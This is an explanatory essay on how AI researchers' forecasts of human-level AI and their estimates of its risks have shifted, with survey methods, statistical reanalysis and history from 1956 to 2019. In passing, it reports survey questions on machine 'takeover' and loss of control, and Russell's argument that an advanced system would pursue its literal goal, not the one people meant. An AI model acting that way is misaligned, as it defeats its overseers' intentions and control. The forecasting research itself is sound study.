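# How AI researchers' beliefs about human-level AI and its risks have changed, and why

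## How to measure a change of mind and look for its cause

Since the 1950s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have forecast when machines will match people at most kinds of work. These forecasts are called timelines. Many researchers have also judged how dangerous such machines would be. Surveys of timelines go back to at least 1972, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 of them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most mental work. It describes a shift in these timelines over about five years, from mid-century towards the near term.

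It is less clear why the dates moved. Researchers may have seen for themselves what new models can do. They may also have taken on the views of colleagues, mentors and public figures, or come to hold views that their employers reward. These explanations are hard to test because much of the evidence is survey averages, which can move without anyone changing their mind.

### What a forecast contains

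Forecasts can be compared only if each includes an event, a definition of the event, a probability and a year. "Human-level AI by 2040" lacks a definition and a probability. One researcher might use it to mean a 10% chance by 2040 and another a 90% chance, so they would disagree widely about how likely human-level AI is by then. A person's "timeline" usually means the year by which they see a 50% chance.

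The most widely used definitions come from the surveys that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are asked to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, to consider what is feasible whether or not anyone adopts it, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Although the two events sound almost identical, the combined forecast in 2023 put a 50% chance on HLMI by 2047 and on FAOL only by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know what accounts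 for the gap.

Other surveys define human-level AI differently. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked their new respondents about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That is a lower bar than HLMI, so an earlier predicted date for it would not show that beliefs had changed. But different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

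Even when the definition stays the same, the wording of a question can change the answers, which is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, so anyone who questions a person twice has to use the same wording both times.

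Beliefs about danger should be recorded separately from beliefs about timing. The AI Impacts surveys ask respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers are conditional probabilities with no date attached. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is roughly the chance that HLMI arrives early enough multiplied by the chance that it then ends in catastrophe. Someone who puts arrival at 50%, and catastrophe given arrival at 10%, has an overall risk estimate of 5%. If they later raise the first figure to 90% and lower the second to 5%, their overall estimate falls to 4.5%, even though they have become far more confident that HLMI will arrive.

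Survey answers about when HLMI will arrive do not always move with answers about how good or bad its effects will be. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast arrival of HLMI moved closer, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the median stayed at 5%. In the 2019 data, Zhang and colleagues found no significant relation between how good a respondent expected the impact to be and how soon they expected HLMI.

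### The same average from different people

The AI Impacts surveys are repeated cross-sections, meaning that the organisers put the questions to a new sample of people who have published at leading AI venues each time. This shows how answers shift across a population, but not whether any individual changed their mind. In a panel, researchers question the same people again and compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. Panels on this subject are rare, and the first to match individual answers had 49 participants.

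A composition effect is a change in the average that comes from different people answering. Suppose a first survey reaches 80 academics, who all say 2060, and 20 company staff, who all say 2040. The mean is (80 × 2060 + 20 × 2040) / 100 = 2056. A second survey reaches 60 academics and 40 company staff. Nobody has changed their mind, but the mean is now (60 × 2060 + 40 × 2040) / 100 = 2052, four years earlier, because company staff make up a larger share of the sample. The median is 2060 both times, but it would jump to 2040 if company staff became a majority. If the organisers recorded where people work, they can report the two groups separately or weight the second sample to match the first survey's 80/20 split.

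The example is realistic. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), 44.4% of new AI PhDs in North America chose industry jobs in 2010, and 65.7% in 2019. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) puts the share at 70% and links it to an over-representation of companies at the major AI conferences, where survey organisers find their samples. But uneven response rates can lower industry's share of respondents. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of people who had and had not answered in 2023, industry staff were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.

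A repeated cross-section can also miss real changes of mind. If half the respondents make their forecasts ten years earlier and the other half make theirs ten years later, everyone has changed their mind but the mean stays the same.

### From three answers to one curve

Each respondent supplies three pairs of a probability and a year. To combine people who answered different wordings, analysts need a whole curve for each person, giving the probability for every future year that the event has happened by then. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers in the 2016 survey, and later analysts mostly followed them. The gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, a shape k and a scale θ in years. The probability of arrival within t years is

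F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) · ∫ x^(k−1) · e^(−x) dx, with the integral running from 0 to t/θ.

Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. The shape k determines how slowly the curve starts to rise, and the scale θ stretches it along the time axis. For each person, a computer looks for the k and θ that minimise the sum of squared gaps, Σ (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², between the three stated probabilities and the curve.

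*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis, reports the median raw answers for HLMI in 2023 among people who named years as 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. If one person gave exactly those answers, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years would fit them well, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at 5, 20 and 50 years.

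A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three, so it doesn't fit everyone's answers closely. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance by year 150, where the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Least-squares fitting treats this as a small error, although the difference in odds is enormous. Gamma curves also eventually approach 100%, so they cannot represent a belief that HLMI may never arrive. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public on a different question, uses more flexible curves because gamma fits lose part of what people said. The choice of curve hardly affects the group forecast, since Adamczewski got almost the same combined result with curves drawn through all three points.

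How analysts combine the curves matters more. In the AI Impacts surveys, they take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Zhang and colleagues instead draw a single curve using the median shape and the median scale. If three people all have a shape of 1, with scales of 10, 30 and 200 years, the first method averages their three curves, while the second draws one curve with a shape of 1 and a scale of 30 years.

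| Method | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three curves | 2.4 | 22 | 241 |
| One curve from the median parameters | 3 | 21 | 69 |

The 50% points are nearly the same, as they were in the real 2019 data. The curves are far apart at their late ends, because the mean includes the slowest forecaster's doubts and the median parameters leave them out. If that forecaster has a large change of mind and halves their scale from 200 years to 100, the 50% point of the mean curve moves from about 22 years to about 19. The curve from the median parameters does not move, because the middle scale is still 30.

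Averaging years instead of probabilities is worse, because answers can run far into the future but not into the past. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that offered a "never" box. The median 50% year was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years, so the mean raw answer for a 90% chance of HLMI is about 457,000 years, while the median is 50. The choice of method also affects headline forecasts. Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers from 2023, took the median of the curves, and got 2073, whereas the published HLMI forecast was 2047. Figures from two survey years are comparable only when they were calculated the same way.

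The curve also helps show what counts as an unchanged belief. Someone who said 2060 in both 2016 and 2022 kept the same date, though the wait shrank from 44 years to 38. If they had said "in 20 years" both times, the wait would have stayed the same and the date would have moved from 2036 to 2042. The date in the AI Impacts forecasts for HLMI barely changed, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022.

A person who has learned nothing new should usually keep neither the same predicted date for HLMI nor the same number of years until it. Six years without HLMI rule out the early part of the curve and leave the rest. For the person with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years, the date by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving is then about 17 years away, or 23 years after the first survey instead of 20. If this person still gives the original date, their forecast has shifted slightly towards earlier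 arrival. With a shape of exactly 1, "in 21 years" remains the right answer every year until HLMI arrives, so a forecaster who keeps postponing the date may be consistent.

### What each cause predicts

Direct exposure means first-hand experience of what AI models can do, through use, testing or access to unreleased systems. The social environment consists of the colleagues, mentors, communities and public figures whose views a researcher encounters. Employer incentives are the pay, shares, career prospects, contracts and loyalty that encourage some views over others. Each should produce a different pattern in the data.

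| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure | Beliefs change after model releases and hands-on use, whatever the employer | Heavy users and non-users move by the same amount |
| Social environment | Changes follow those of colleagues or prominent figures, and cluster in networks | People move at the same time regardless of whom they know |
| Employer incentives | Beliefs change on joining or leaving, and public answers differ from anonymous ones | People give the same forecast before, during and after a job |

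Clusters alone are weak evidence of influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, show that, without strong assumptions, data on who knows whom cannot distinguish people who influence each other from like-minded people who sought each other out. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that people with ties to one another also share surroundings. Two colleagues who shorten their timelines in the same month may have persuaded each other, or both may have spent that month using the same new model. Even if they changed their minds just after a model's release, persuasion could still be the cause, because a striking model also gets people talking to each other.

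If staff trusted a survey's anonymity, a gap between their public and anonymous answers would be a fairly clear sign of employer incentives. The absence of a gap would be much weaker evidence that incentives had no effect, because people who have to argue for a position come to believe it. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at tournaments where the organisers assign sides at random. Before the debate started, debaters were more inclined to believe facts that helped their own side and more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Both effects were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Neither an hour of hearing the other side nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers removed them. The debaters were students and graduates who held their positions for an afternoon, and it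 is unknown whether salaried researchers shift more or less over several years. But even an honest anonymous answer may well reflect the employer's influence.

### Selection and private information

If company staff expect AGI sooner than academics do, incentives are one possible reason. Another is selection, since people who already expected AGI sooner may have been more likely to apply, receive offers and stay. Companies also choose whom to hire. Among 60,701 AI researchers in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), about 8% had moved from academia to industry. Papers by researchers in industry drew about twice as many citations on average as those by academics, which may mean that companies pick established or rising stars. The people who join companies are therefore not a random sample of the field, so a gap between staff and academics at a single moment cannot show whether the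 job changed anyone's mind.

Employees of frontier companies, which train the most capable models, may shorten their timelines after joining because they know more, rather than because of their shares and salary. These companies have systems that outsiders have not seen, and they can measure how much of their own research AI already does. Sarma and colleagues regard this as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains, and think outsiders would be far less reliable at inferring it from indirect signs. If staff were reacting to an unreleased model, outsiders' views should move towards theirs once the model is public. Outsiders would have no such reason to adopt a view that rests on shares and salary. Public statements are a poor source of evidence about what staff were reacting to, because a contract may forbid them to mention it.

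### Comparing people who join a company with people who do not

The best available design uses a panel. It measures forecasts before anyone changes jobs, and again afterwards, both for people who join a company and for similar people who do not. Say the future joiners start at 2040 on average and the comparison group at 2050. Two years later the joiners say 2034 and the others 2047. The estimate is the difference between the two changes:

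(2034 − 2040) − (2047 − 2050) = −6 − (−3) = −3 years.

The ten-year gap at the start is due to selection. Of the six years the joiners moved, three are the change everyone went through, and the other three are the estimated effect of joining.

*Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (Girardi, 2024) describes a survey of 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, some taking microeconomics courses and others a nutrition course, at the start and end of a semester. The economics students were much more favourable to markets and slightly less generous, but they already were at the start. Over the semester the two groups changed in similar ways, except possibly in their views on immigration policy. A survey taken only at the end would have made differences between the students who chose each course look like an effect of teaching.

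Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Its key assumption, as *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (2026) sets out, is parallel trends, which here means that without the move, the joiners' average would have changed by as much as the others' did. This is doubtful, because a shortening timeline may be what leads a researcher to apply to a frontier company, in which case the change of mind caused the move. A second survey before the move would show whether the joiners' timelines were already shortening faster than the others'.

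The estimated effect can also depend on whether changes are measured in years or in proportions. Suppose everyone halves the wait they expect after a new model is released. A joiner who expected ten years now expects five, and an academic who expected forty now expects twenty. The academic's estimate has fallen by 15 more years, so the calculation in years would suggest that joining a company lengthens timelines. In proportions, both estimates have fallen by half, so the estimated effect is zero. More generally, according to *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025), trends that are parallel on one scale are typically not parallel on another.

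*Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) describes a way round this, which is to compare joiners with non-joiners whose earlier answers had the same distribution. The later gap between the groups then gives the effect under any of three standard sets of assumptions. However, fewer people are suitable for this comparison. Survey answers are also noisy, and academics whose first answer happened to be unusually early will tend to drift back towards their normal view, which would look like an effect of not joining.

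Even a well-matched comparison measures only the combined effect of the pay, shares, new colleagues and unreleased models that come with joining a frontier AI company. Separating these effects requires more comparison groups, such as outside testers who see the models early but aren't paid a salary, or people who join companies that don't train frontier models. People who leave are also useful to study, because they lose the salary but keep what they learned. If their timelines lengthen again after they leave, private information is a poor explanation for why their timelines shortened. This test works best for people who have sold their shares and whose friends work elsewhere.

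## 1956 to 2013: early predictions and the first surveys

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. The organisers wrote in their proposal (quoted in *Dr. Dobb's*) that they thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The first known survey of the field was in 1972, so evidence of what researchers expected before then comes from talks, articles and later recollections. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous predictions to their original texts.

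### Optimists and sceptics before 1970

Some early predictions deserve their reputation for boldness. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good expected a machine that could design better machines, which would in turn design even better ones, a process he called an intelligence explosion. In 1959 he guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in 1970 he guessed 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate was 16 to 24 years away each time.

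Other predictions have been exaggerated as people repeated them. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in rough physical work and face-to-face services. His prediction falls short of HLMI as AI Impacts later defined it. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and a colleague who had spent time with the reporter said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

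Some well-credentialed people were also sceptical. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a participant at Dartmouth, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, Minsky and John McCarthy, another founder of the field, tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, to be more optimistic, but he replied that he was "not at all converted". In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long critique of the methods then in use, which Muehlhauser considers largely correct. Most early papers in the field gave no date for human-level AI. People who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the famous predictions are a poor guide to what the average researcher believed.

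By the mid-1970s the optimists had become more cautious. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy started Stanford's AI project in 1963 to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. In 1977 McCarthy said it would take "five to 500 years" and that the field needed conceptual breakthroughs first.

### The perceptron dispute

Researchers also disagreed about how to build an intelligent machine. Many wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to rules. Others trained neural networks, which are made of simple connected units and learn by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections. The best-known network was the perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold.

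In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about the limits of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. In the simplest example, such a network cannot detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, when each is either 0 or 1. The network multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold θ. If both inputs are 0, the total is 0 and the output must be "no", so θ cannot be below 0. If only one input is 1, the output must be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each be larger than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is larger than 2θ, and therefore larger than θ, so the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1. A second layer of units removes the problem, but researchers had no good general method for training one.

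Minsky and Papert had proved nothing this damaging about networks with several layers, which they only judged to be unpromising. The field nevertheless took their book as a verdict on neural networks in general. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on interviews with participants and attributed this to the resources behind each side. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already chosen to back symbolic AI. Its centres at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford had privileged access to computers, which were improving quickly in ways that suited symbolic programs. Rosenblatt's grants had "melted like summer snow", as a colleague at Cornell put it. David Block, an ally of Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but this had little effect. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of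 the Perceptrons Controversy*, adds that the revival of neural networks in the late 1980s led researchers to rewrite the history of the dispute.

Olazaran's method partly determines the explanation. Olazaran assumes, as is common in the sociology of science, that one side's technical superiority is a result of how a dispute ends and so cannot be what ended it. Under that assumption, no evidence could show that researchers left neural networks because the networks weren't working well enough. Yet Olazaran's history includes technical reasons for leaving. Nobody had worked out how to train multilayer networks, and two of the main groups, Bernard Widrow's and one at the Stanford Research Institute, had given up on neural networks before the book came out.

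David Marr, one researcher who changed sides, explained why. He worked on models of neurons around 1970 and later on computer vision in the symbolic tradition. He wrote that in the early 1970s it became clear that there was no account of what task the brain was performing, independent of the neurons that performed it. Olazaran treats the move as a reflection of how the dispute had ended. Marr's statement fits that reading, but the scientific argument may also have persuaded him, because by then both it and prevailing opinion supported the move.

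The dispute was about methods and produced no timelines, but it affected who remained in the field to give them. In the 1970s neural network research survived mainly at the edges of AI, in neuroscience and psychology, and more in Europe than in the United States. A poll of American AI researchers at the time would have reached few people who worked on neural networks.

### Michie's survey and the Lighthill report

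Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh, published the first known survey of AI timelines in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973). It was a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field. They estimated the number of years before a "computing system exhibiting intelligence at adult human level", with no further definition and no stated probability. Muehlhauser gives the answers from a table in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973).

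| Years until adult human-level intelligence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 27% |
| 20 to 50 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 42% |

The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that this is longer than the 30 to 40 years typical of later surveys. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Even so, by 1972 AI researchers as a group were not as wildly optimistic as their reputation suggests.

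The poll also had a question about the risk of an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few overwhelming. Michie did not define these words, so it is impossible to convert them into probabilities and compare them with later surveys. He also did not explain how the 67 were chosen. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* says it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

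Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found from archives that Michie had used the same questionnaire in June 1972, at a ten-person conference on the social implications of machine intelligence at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Michie gave participants one copy for the first day and one for the last. No new machine appeared during those five days, so any shift in the answers would have suggested that the discussion caused it. Powell does not report how the two sets of answers compared.

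Michie was organising the conference while his funding was under threat. The Science Research Council, which paid for much of British university research, had asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to review the field. The council published his July 1972 survey in *Artificial Intelligence* the following year (Lighthill, 1973). The survey recommended moving money from building robots to industrial and biomedical applications, and was especially critical of Michie's research. According to histories that Muehlhauser cites, the British government then ended support for AI in all but two universities.

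Powell argues that the threat influenced what researchers were prepared to say about danger. In April 1971 Michie planned a conference entirely about threats, with the "social responsibility" of researchers in its title. By the time it met, "implications" had replaced "responsibility" in the title, and benefits had been added to the agenda. The participants still listed serious risks, including loss of control over systems too complex to understand. But in their joint conclusion, which they shared with the foundation that had paid for the meeting, they called for no action and put the matter off until the technology had developed further. The timing fits Powell's argument, but the evidence is only an agenda and a public statement, and the participants may have believed what they signed. McCarthy, for example, thought that more advanced AI would itself help people choose better policies.

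### Expert systems

Funding for AI returned in the early 1980s. Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a narrow field, had begun to pay for themselves. One, R1, configured customers' orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year programme to build intelligent computers in 1981, and the United States and Britain responded with their own. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but by then it had begun to decline. Expert systems were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and many AI companies went out of business.

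Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about commercial products, with little talk of human-level AI. At a 1984 panel of senior researchers, Drew McDermott described "deep unease" among people who had worked in the field for more than about four years, and warned of an "AI winter" if expectations ran too high. The largest collection of dated predictions has only three from individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated growth in computing power to predict when computers would match an estimate of the brain's power, and had little to do with expert systems.

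Funding for AI increased enormously, but published forecasts of human-level AI did not become more common. This is the best evidence from the period against funding as a direct cause of short timelines. The people urging restraint were those who had lived through the 1960s.

### Small surveys from 2006 to 2013

When organisers began to poll researchers again in the 2000s, they mostly asked whoever was attending a conference. In 2006 Dartmouth College held a meeting to mark the workshop's fiftieth anniversary. The meeting's director, the philosopher James Moor, asked attendees when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one percent said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

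Three years later, respondents at a different meeting were far more optimistic. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?*, surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for researchers trying to build general intelligence. They gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires convincing a judge in conversation that it is human. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 answers at an Oxford conference on the subject, and the median year for human-level machine intelligence was 2050. The Dartmouth question set a higher bar, which explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably due to who attended, because people who think machines can't have general intelligence seldom go to conferences about building it.

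Müller and Bostrom asked four groups the same questions in 2012 and 2013, which makes the effect of the venue easier to see. They defined HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than AI Impacts later used.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
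| Attendees of a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Attendees of two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 18% |

The AGI attendees were 20% of the people invited but 42% of those who replied, and the overall median is the same as theirs. This makes a difference of about a decade in the timing estimates. It matters more for the danger estimates, because AGI attendees gave an extremely bad outcome three times the probability that the most-cited authors did. If the four groups were weighted equally, the overall probability of such an outcome would be 14% instead of 18%. Inviting a different mix of people could therefore change the results substantially, even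 if no one's views had changed.

The most-cited authors' low figure is closer to the official position of the profession at the time. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, set up a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. The interim report that Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, published in 2009 recorded overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists dwelt too much on such outcomes, but it supported more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems. The report shows what senior researchers were willing to endorse in their society's name, but Horvitz chose the panel and the report gives no individual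 answers or probabilities, so we can't tell from it how many had private doubts.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of predictions

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 95 published predictions that gave a date for human-level AI. They took these from a collection assembled for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and used them to test three popular suspicions about such forecasts.

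Armstrong and Sotala tested three suspicions about predictions of human-level AI. The first was that experts know no more than anyone else. They found that expert predictions contradicted each other widely and, as a group, were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. The second was that human-level AI is always predicted to be about twenty years away. The most common predictions did put it 15 to 25 years ahead, among experts and non-experts alike. The third was that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, in time to benefit from it. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no such pattern.

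The collection is weaker evidence than these results suggest. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 individual forecasts in a later version and found that 46 came from only three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that the blogger Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website that MIRI had created. People with other contacts might have assembled a quite different set. Much of the collection also relied on secondary sources, and Grace found that one apparently separate early survey was a duplicate of Michie's.

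The result about experts has held up worst. *Group Differences in AI Predictions* (AI Impacts, 2015) separated AGI researchers from other AI researchers and found that the AGI researchers gave considerably earlier dates and were about as optimistic as futurists. Averaging the two groups of experts together had hidden this difference.

A cluster of predictions about twenty years out does not show that people have always predicted AI to be twenty years away, particularly when only three of those predictions date from the two decades after 1970. Michie's respondents are a counterexample, since their median prediction was 50 years. Grace notes that people who volunteer predictions in public tend to be more optimistic than those who answer surveys. The finding about lifetimes has held up best, since AI Impacts also found little sign that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own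 lives.

### Funding, community and failed demonstrations

Michie's respondents gave their long timelines in 1972, before the council had published Lighthill's report. This order suggests that the withdrawal of government funding did not cause researchers to lower their expectations. Some earlier cuts could have influenced them. The US government had cancelled its machine translation projects after a critical review in 1966, and from 1970 Congress required Pentagon research to have direct military relevance. But reviewers and researchers were looking at the same disappointing programs. The computer designer Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" as a first-year student in 1974. A few years later, as a graduate student there, Hillis saw that methods which had worked in simple demonstrations were failing on larger problems. Such failures could have separately lengthened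 researchers' timelines and persuaded governments to cut funding.

Historians disagree about when the funding collapse happened. Some start the first AI winter around 1973, while the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, in a 2009 history, called roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, observes that insiders and developers wrote most of the histories of AI, so the explanations of why expectations fell come largely from people whose own expectations were in question.

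Funding probably had a stronger effect on who stayed in the field than on what any individual believed. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons with hardly any money, and there is no sign that he changed his mind, but he could no longer recruit others. Attendees answered the surveys at AGI conferences from 2009 to 2012 only once, so the results can't show whether people came because they already held certain beliefs or adopted those beliefs from their peers.

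## 2016 to 2019: repeated surveys and the first follow-up of the same people

Most surveys up to 2013 went to attendees of one conference or members of one society. In May and June 2016, Grace and four colleagues invited every author from the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, to take a survey. Of 1,634 authors, 352 replied (21%), and 82% of respondents worked in universities. The invitation did not mention the subject, so people with strong views on human-level AI had no special reason to take part. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, respondents had fewer citations than non-respondents and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). Neither trait predicted when a respondent expected HLMI.

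### What researchers expected in 2016

The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, by 2061. A separate group, asked about full automation of labor (FAOL), gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The raw answers in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) contain a stranger inconsistency. Among people who named years, the median wait was 40 years for machines that can do every task, but the group asked about occupations gave 50 years for machines that can do the job of an AI researcher, even though that job is included in "every task". The HLMI date is therefore very unlikely to have come from adding up forecasts for particular kinds of work.

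The median respondent put the probability of an "extremely good" long-run outcome at 20%, "on balance good" at 25%, neutral at 20%, "on balance bad" at 10% and "extremely bad" at 5%. Respondents also read a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a highly advanced system would pursue exactly the goal people gave it and not the one they meant. Seventy percent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but 63% thought it was less valuable to work on at the time than other problems in the field.

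### Researchers educated in Asia and in North America

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those who took it in North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The gap between China (28 years) and the United States (76) was similar. In a regression that also included gender, seniority, citations and question wording, the North American group expected to wait about 2.9 times as long as the Asian group. The gap varied greatly from question to question.

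| Years until a 50% chance, 2016 | First degree in Asia | First degree in North America | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 10.6 | 1.0 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 20.2 | 2.0 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 41.0 | 1.3 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 123.6 | 1.1 |
| All occupations (FAOL) | 104.2 | 168.6 | 1.6 |
| All tasks (HLMI) | 30 | 74 | 2.5 |

The two groups published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, so published results alone are unlikely to explain the difference. Their social environment might, including their teachers, classmates and national press. The survey recorded where people had studied but not whom they worked with. Among respondents to Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey, 39% had a first degree from Asia but only 12% worked there, so most of the Asian-educated researchers worked elsewhere. As a group, the Asian-educated researchers still gave earlier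 dates. If current colleagues had a strong influence, the gap should be smaller among people who have moved, and smallest among those who moved long ago. Neither survey reports that comparison.

Another result suggests that researchers rarely compared their forecasts. More than half of those asked in 2016 guessed that they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, even though individual forecasts differed by many decades. People who had often discussed the subject with colleagues would probably have noticed such large differences.

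General national optimism about technology is a poor explanation, because it should also have shortened the Asian group's forecasts for truck drivers and AI researchers. The late North American dates also don't match the American public's 50% date, which was 2026 in *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter on a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). The two groups may have understood the HLMI question differently, or the researchers who leave Asia, or who publish at these conferences from there, may be unusual. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since Grace and colleagues found it again in 2022 and 2023. The gap is consistent with an influence of early education or professional culture, but it is weak evidence that researchers persuade one another.

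### New respondents in 2019

In September and October 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. Some copies of the survey lacked questions because of a technical error, so they sent a corrected version in March 2020. They received 524 responses (20%), of which 296 contained usable forecasts. These forecasts gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. When they reanalysed the 2016 answers with the same method, they got 2058, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

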